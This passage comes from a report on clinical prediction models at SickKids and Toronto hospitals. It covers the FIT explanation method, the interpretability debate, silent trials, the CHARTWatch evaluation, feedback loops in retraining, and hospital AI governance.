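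3. It keeps the real heart rate from 2:10 and replaces every other new measurement with values from the generator. These values fit both the child's past and the real heart rate.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the main model's predictions. The average estimates what the model would have predicted if heart rate had been the only new information.
5. The closer this average is to the full prediction, the higher the score for heart rate.

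In symbols:

score = KL(full prediction ‖ earlier prediction) − KL(full prediction ‖ prediction from heart rate alone)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The first term is the whole shift, and the second is the part that heart rate does not explain.

In a made-up case, the predicted risk of arrest rises from 10% to 40% at 2:10, a shift of 0.31. FIT then tests three measurements one at a time:

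| Only new measurement kept | Predicted risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 35% | 0.31 |
| Blood pressure | 12% | 0.06 |
| Oxygen level | 5% | −0.24 |

Heart rate accounts for almost all of the rise. Blood pressure adds little, and the oxygen reading on its own would have moved the prediction the wrong way. The team can show when the risk began to change, and which signal changed it, by repeating the calculation for every minute. FIT can also score a group of measurements together, which matters when neither heart rate nor blood pressure is alarming alone but the combination is.

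To test the scores, the researchers built three simulated datasets for which they already knew the right answer. In the simplest, a spike in one of three signals changed the outcome. Most methods did well on it, and a simpler method that swaps in random past values beat FIT on one of the two main measures. FIT was clearly better on the harder datasets, where the important signal changed over time. In one of them, it had a 0.80 chance of ranking an important measurement above an unimportant one, compared with 0.57 for the next best method.

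That result is less reassuring for a clinician than it sounds, because important measurements were rare in the simulation, as arrests are on a ward. A stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, falls when a method highlights many irrelevant measurements. By this measure, FIT scored 0.17 out of 1, far better than the next best method's 0.04, but many of the measurements it highlighted would still have been irrelevant.

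Tonekaboni and colleagues had themselves warned in 2019 that counterfactual explanations could overload intensive care staff when they have little time to act. FIT partly avoids this problem because it uses counterfactuals only in its calculations, so a clinician could see just a short list of signals and times.

### Should accuracy count for more than an explanation?

Some philosophers think that hospitals should worry less about explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) describe this position in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* before arguing against it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that patients need effective treatments more than they need doctors who can explain them. If a simpler model is less accurate, more patients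 may die when hospitals choose it, and London calls a blanket preference for such models "a lethal prejudice".

Explanations can also mislead. A method such as FIT adds an explanation to a model that remains too complex to read, and Hatherley and colleagues point out that such an explanation is only an approximation. It adds a source of error, because a clinician has to trust both the model and the method that explains it. If FIT's generator produced unrealistic blood pressures, for example, its scores for heart rate would also be unreliable. Even a faithful explanation may give no reason to believe the prediction. Software can highlight the part of a breast scan that led it to call a patient high-risk, but this doesn't show a doctor who disagrees why the prediction is right.

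Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend models that people can understand directly. They argue that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the output well, and that clinicians may reject a model they cannot interpret. The University of Pennsylvania's sepsis alerts hardly changed care, which supports the first point. But this does not show that an explanation would have helped, because staff usually already suspected the problem. There may also be a legal reason to want explanations. At the 2022 workshop on Goldenberg's project, one discussion group suggested that a physician who overrides an unexplained prediction could find it harder to justify that decision if the patient is then harmed.

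One way around added explanations is to build a model that is readable from the start. A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, draws a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the results:

risk score = *f*₁(heart rate) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(oxygen level) + …

The heart-rate curve shows a doctor at which values the risk rises. *How interpretable and trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), which Goldenberg co-wrote, found that different ways of training a GAM can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves, and that models using only a few measurements can miss patterns in small groups of patients. A readable model can therefore still mislead a doctor about the data.

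London's argument is strongest for a five-minute arrest alarm, because the right response is to go to the bed at once, and a nurse can do that without knowing which signal set off the alarm. It is weaker for the two-hour deterioration score, because a falling oxygen level and a falling blood pressure need different treatments. Goldenberg's team made explanations more important when they widened the tool's purpose in order to reduce false alarms.

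Clinicians may want explanations that don't lead to better decisions. The 2019 interviews recorded clinicians' preferences, and the simulations tested whether FIT found the right measurements. The 2022 trial plan came closer to measuring decisions. Clinicians would estimate a patient's risk, see the model's trend line and then estimate the risk again. Comparing the two estimates could show how far a prediction changes a clinician's mind. To find out whether an explanation helps, the team would also need to show it to some clinicians and not others, then check whose judgements were more often right.

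## Testing, approving and monitoring a model

A model that did well on old records still has to work with a hospital's live data, which often arrive late or incomplete. Hospitals check this with a silent trial, which has five steps:

1. Engineers connect the model to live data. This exposes delays that old records hide. As Drysdale and colleagues noted, a result can take time to pass from the main record system into the database that researchers use.
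2. The model makes predictions about current patients, and the team hides these predictions from the treating clinicians. Several teams at the 2019 symposium had someone else check each prediction and pass it on for action if it seemed right. This catches obvious errors, but the trial is then no longer fully silent.
3. Researchers compare the predictions with what happened. On old records, a team can test a model exactly 72 hours before each infection, which flatters the model. On a ward, nobody knows when that moment is.
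4. They check the results for each group of patients. On the imaginary ward described earlier, the model caught two of five arrests in newborns in a year. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in newborns would run from 12% to 77%, so a year would be too short to show whether it serves them worse than older children.
5. The hospital decides whether to switch the model on, change it or abandon it.

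The decision is easier to defend if the team agrees beforehand on what counts as good enough. Goldenberg co-wrote a paper on this preparation, *Preparing a Clinical Support Model for Silent Mode in General Internal Medicine* (Nestor, McCoy and colleagues, 2020). Clinicians on a general medicine ward said they would accept two false alarms for each correct one, so the team aimed for a positive predictive value of at least 40%, which left some margin.

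In the last test before the silent trial, the model's positive predictive value was 48% when the team scored each six-hour period separately and 71% when it scored whole hospital stays. Sensitivity was 25% by period and 40% by stay. If a patient deteriorates more than 24 hours after a warning, scoring by period counts the warning as false, while scoring by stay counts it as correct. A team that chose its scoring method after seeing the results could make a weak model look acceptable.

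### Which SickKids models are in use

SickKids' *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*, an undated page, describes four models in silent trials. Before a doctor sees an emergency patient, one of the models identifies which scans and laboratory tests the child needs. Based on early research, not trial results, the team expected it to speed up care for more than 22% of emergency patients and save two to three hours on average.

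In 2025, SickKids was also starting to test the heart-rhythm model at the Sainte-Justine hospital. The model looks for junctional ectopic tachycardia (JET). Azedah Assadi, a nurse practitioner in cardiac critical care, told SickKids that JET is easy to address if staff catch it early.

Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025) gives the fullest account of the emergency department. The table also draws on the hospital's own pages.

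| Model | What it does | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health alert | Calls the psychiatric team when triage notes suggest a crisis | In use, March 2025 |
| Appendicitis model | Speeds up the ordering of tests before a doctor sees the child | Probably in a silent trial, March 2025 |
| Sickle cell alert | Warns staff when a child in pain has waited too long | "Soon" to be deployed, March 2025 |
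| JET detector | Flags a dangerous heart rhythm | Silent trial, 2025 |
| Hydronephrosis model | Helps decide which children with this kidney disorder need surgery | In a silent trial, on the undated page |
| Chemotherapy model | Identifies children at high risk of vomiting | Described as helping to predict risk, March 2026 |
| Drug-gene testing model | Identifies children who may benefit from a genetic test before treatment | Described as helping to predict benefit, June 2026 |

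Robert Greer, the AI programme's technical director, expected the emergency models to be in clinical use by early 2026. In March 2026, SickKids wrote that AI tools in the emergency department were helping clinicians identify patients' needs earlier, but it did not name the tools or report any change in waiting times. The mental health alert is therefore the clearest case of a model in use, though the chemotherapy and drug-gene models are probably in use too. None of these descriptions includes a measured effect on patients.

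### CHARTWatch and the question of benefit

A silent trial cannot show whether a warning helps patients, because nobody treating them acts on it. Some of the best local evidence comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used an early-warning system called CHARTWatch on its general medicine wards since October 2020. It alerts doctors and nurses to patients at high risk of unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. The model that Nestor and colleagues prepared for a silent trial was almost certainly an early version of CHARTWatch, since several of the same people developed both for the same kind of ward. Goldenberg is not an author of the main evaluation of CHARTWatch, by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024).

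Global News (2024) reported the main result, a 26% reduction in non-palliative deaths when the hospital used the tool. The researchers did not assign patients to CHARTWatch at random. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, they studied 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the launch, and 8,470 admissions to other medical units that did not get the alerts. The other units help to show what would have happened anyway:

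estimated effect = change on wards with alerts − change on wards without alerts

In a made-up example, deaths fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 patients on wards with alerts, and from 20 to 18 on other wards. That is a 25% fall on the wards with alerts, but only three of the five deaths avoided per 1,000 go beyond the general trend. The 26% fall for CHARTWatch is also a before-and-after figure. The evaluation ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the Covid-19 pandemic was changing both the patients and the way hospitals worked. Staff also had a set procedure for responding to high-risk alerts, which may itself explain part of the fall in deaths.

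NEJM Journal Watch describes a stronger test of a different early-warning system, which analyses nurses' records. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment makes it much less likely that something else caused the difference. The trial shows that this kind of warning can save lives, but it does not show that CHARTWatch or any SickKids model does.

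Later work at St. Michael's looked at how clinicians responded to 100 consecutive CHARTWatch alerts. Colacci, Adam and colleagues, including Goldenberg, reported the results in a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. So perhaps a third of the alerts gave clinicians new information that they believed. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* evaluates CHARTWatch by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood, repeating the group check from the silent trial once alerts could affect care.

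### Drift and the feedback loop

A model can become less accurate after a successful trial, and hospitals need to know why before they retrain it. If the cause is drift, meaning changes outside the model, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. But this can make the problem worse if the cause is a feedback loop, which comes from the model's own predictions.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and a model flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Staff act on half of these false alerts, and as a result 45 healthy patients are recorded as ill.

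wrong records = share of false alerts that staff follow × false-alarm rate × healthy patients = 0.5 × 0.1 × 900 = 45

The hospital now has 145 recorded cases, 45 of which (31%) are wrong. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it learns to classify patients like those 45 as ill and flags more of them next time.

The records also make the model look better than it is. If it flagged 70 of the 100 patients who were really ill, its true sensitivity is 70%, but calculated from the records, it is 79% (115 of 145 cases). Its true positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 44%, but calculated from the records, it is 72%.

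Goldenberg studied this loop with George Adam, whom Goldenberg Lab's *The Team* lists as one of her PhD students. In their main example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors believe it and replace treatment with palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. Each year a model predicted which patients would die. The researchers then changed the records of some survivors it had wrongly flagged to say that they had died, and retrained the model. Retraining every year worked much better than training only on the first two years when the records were left unchanged, but worse when they were altered.

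Some standard safeguards failed in the simulation. In one test, the false-alarm rate kept rising from an initial 20%, but the area under the curve stayed almost flat because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order. Retraining on only the most recent year of data was among the worst options, although earlier work by Goldenberg and others had found that this method adapted fastest when the same hospital changed its record software. A hospital that retrains this way to handle drift could therefore speed up a feedback loop.

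False alarms increased more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues concluded that hospitals should teach clinicians about a model's limits. But deterioration was fastest in the versions where doctors always believed the model, and no hospital should expect its doctors to do that. The researchers called the study a worst-case analysis.

### What can slow the loop

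One warning sign of the loop is a sudden rise in sensitivity after deployment, like the false improvement from 70% to 79% above. Adam and colleagues tested for such a rise. With a model trained on 100 patients, the test needed 40 new patients to detect the loop, but by then the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 training patients, it needed 440 new ones, and the rate had hardly changed. The test cannot show why sensitivity rose, because a change in the patients can also raise it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists the task of telling these causes apart as unsolved.

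Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tried several ways to prevent the damage, using the same Boston data and two datasets on income and credit. One of the simplest was to raise the alert threshold. The threshold with the best initial F1 score produced false alarms for 19% of patients who would have survived. A higher threshold with a slightly worse initial score cut this to 9%, and the model performed better over the following years. But a higher threshold also misses more cases, and clinicians would have to decide how many more they can accept.

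Simpler models also lasted longer. The most complex neural network did better than a simple model when the records were clean, but it learned the false ones faster. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its data too closely reduced the problem. Keeping the original training records at each update also reduced it, though a hospital whose patients have changed may have good reason to discard old data.

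On the hospital data, the most effective method was to retrain without any of the new patients the model had flagged. In the worked example, this removes the 45 false cases but also 70 real ones. The remaining 840 patients would include only 30 who are ill, or 3.6% instead of 10%, and the model had missed all 30. More selective methods were less successful. On the credit data, none of the methods for finding individual wrong records did better than chance.

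The paper also proposes asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. Engineers could then leave out cases where the prediction seems unreliable. Comparing the two opinions would show how much the model sways clinicians, but collecting them takes staff time, and the paper does not test the idea on a ward.

The loop can also run the other way when a model works well, as on the imaginary ward, where preventing arrests made real warning signs look harmless. The 2022 simulations did not include this case, but it is the main danger for a system such as CHARTWatch. Colacci and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by combining clinicians' survey answers with a review of patients' charts and then simulating repeated retraining. In the simulation closest to CHARTWatch, where an alert prevented the bad outcome 10% of the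 time, each retraining lowered the area under the curve by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

Leaving out patients who had an alert but no emergency seemed to help, but it also discards the real false alarms, which the model needs to learn from its mistakes. The result is reassuring about a single update at one hospital, but less so for a hospital that plans to retrain every few months or whose alerts prevent more emergencies. Adam and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a silent trial cannot detect either form of the loop, because the hidden predictions do not affect the records.

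### Who approves a model at SickKids

SickKids requires the SKAI Service to assess every AI system, whether the hospital built or bought it, before anyone uses it for clinical care, clinical operations or business operations. The service also monitors systems after deployment, which matters because drift and feedback loops appear only then. Greer told Canadian Healthcare Technology that SickKids had written its own policies and standards while government regulation was still changing.

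Goldenberg described the service in a written statement for its launch in March 2025. "All the necessary expertise sits at the table," she told SickKids, "from legal, ethics and IT to nursing, engineering and computer science." This is close to the team that she and her co-authors recommended in their 2019 guidelines. Her list does not include patients or families, as those guidelines recommended, although "person-centricity" is one of the programme's stated principles.

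In 2022, Goldenberg, McCradden and colleagues published a research ethics framework for medical machine learning. It has three stages: exploring existing data, evaluating the model silently, and studying it prospectively in clinical care. Ethical oversight continues through all three. Clinicians can use the model's output in the last stage, so that stage addresses questions a silent trial leaves unanswered. SickKids' public description of the SKAI Service does not specify when a model needs a prospective study before routine use.

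The service helps teams develop AI systems and also decides whether those systems are ready, and these two roles are in tension. Its other co-lead, the emergency physician Devin Singh, helped develop the emergency department models and is chief executive of Hero AI, a company that works on such tools. Goldenberg has a similar problem, though no company is involved, because her lab's cardiac arrest model would need approval from the service she co-leads. Donors add some pressure to show results. In October 2026 BetaKit reported a $3-million gift to the programme, which also created an award first given to Singh.

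None of this shows that the service has approved a bad system. Combining the two roles can be practical, because the people who build models often know best how those models fail, and few hospitals have enough specialists for two teams. But developers tend to judge their own work generously, and the choice of scoring method in the general medicine test shows how much room there is for judgement.

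SickKids has published several safeguards, including the compulsory assessment, continued monitoring, and principles on safety, accountability and transparency. On its public pages about the service, it does not explain who makes the decision when a co-lead developed the system or has a financial interest in it. The hospital may have internal rules on this. Publishing them, along with the results of silent trials, would let outsiders judge whether the reviewers are independent enough.

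Others may worry more that review keeps useful tools from patients. If a system worked as well as the one in the randomised trial, a hospital with 10,000 similar admissions a year would avoid about 40 deaths annually, so a six-month delay would mean about 20 more deaths. Singh told SickKids that the service would "streamline" development and deployment, and Greer called the hospital "somewhat conservative" because patient safety comes first. Greer also expects the vast majority of SickKids's models to fail. That is a good reason to keep the review but make it quick, since a hospital cannot know beforehand which model would save lives.

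### The October 2026 governance framework

T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto centre for AI in medicine where Goldenberg co-leads research, released a free governance framework for hospitals on 26 October 2026. All 15 members of Toronto's network of teaching hospitals contributed to it. The announcement names two co-authors: Muhammad Mamdani, who directs the centre and also worked on CHARTWatch, and Abhishek Moturu, whom Goldenberg Lab lists as one of her PhD students. It does not name Goldenberg, so the framework is not evidence of her views.

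Much of the framework matches the SickKids policy, including assessment before use and monitoring afterwards. It sets out responsibilities and approval processes that any hospital can adopt, whereas SickKids describes its own only in outline. T-CAIREM stresses that approval should depend on the task. A hospital that has approved a system for drafting clinical notes may need an entirely different assessment before using it to recommend treatment. The framework also covers retiring a system, which SickKids' public account of the SKAI Service does not mention.
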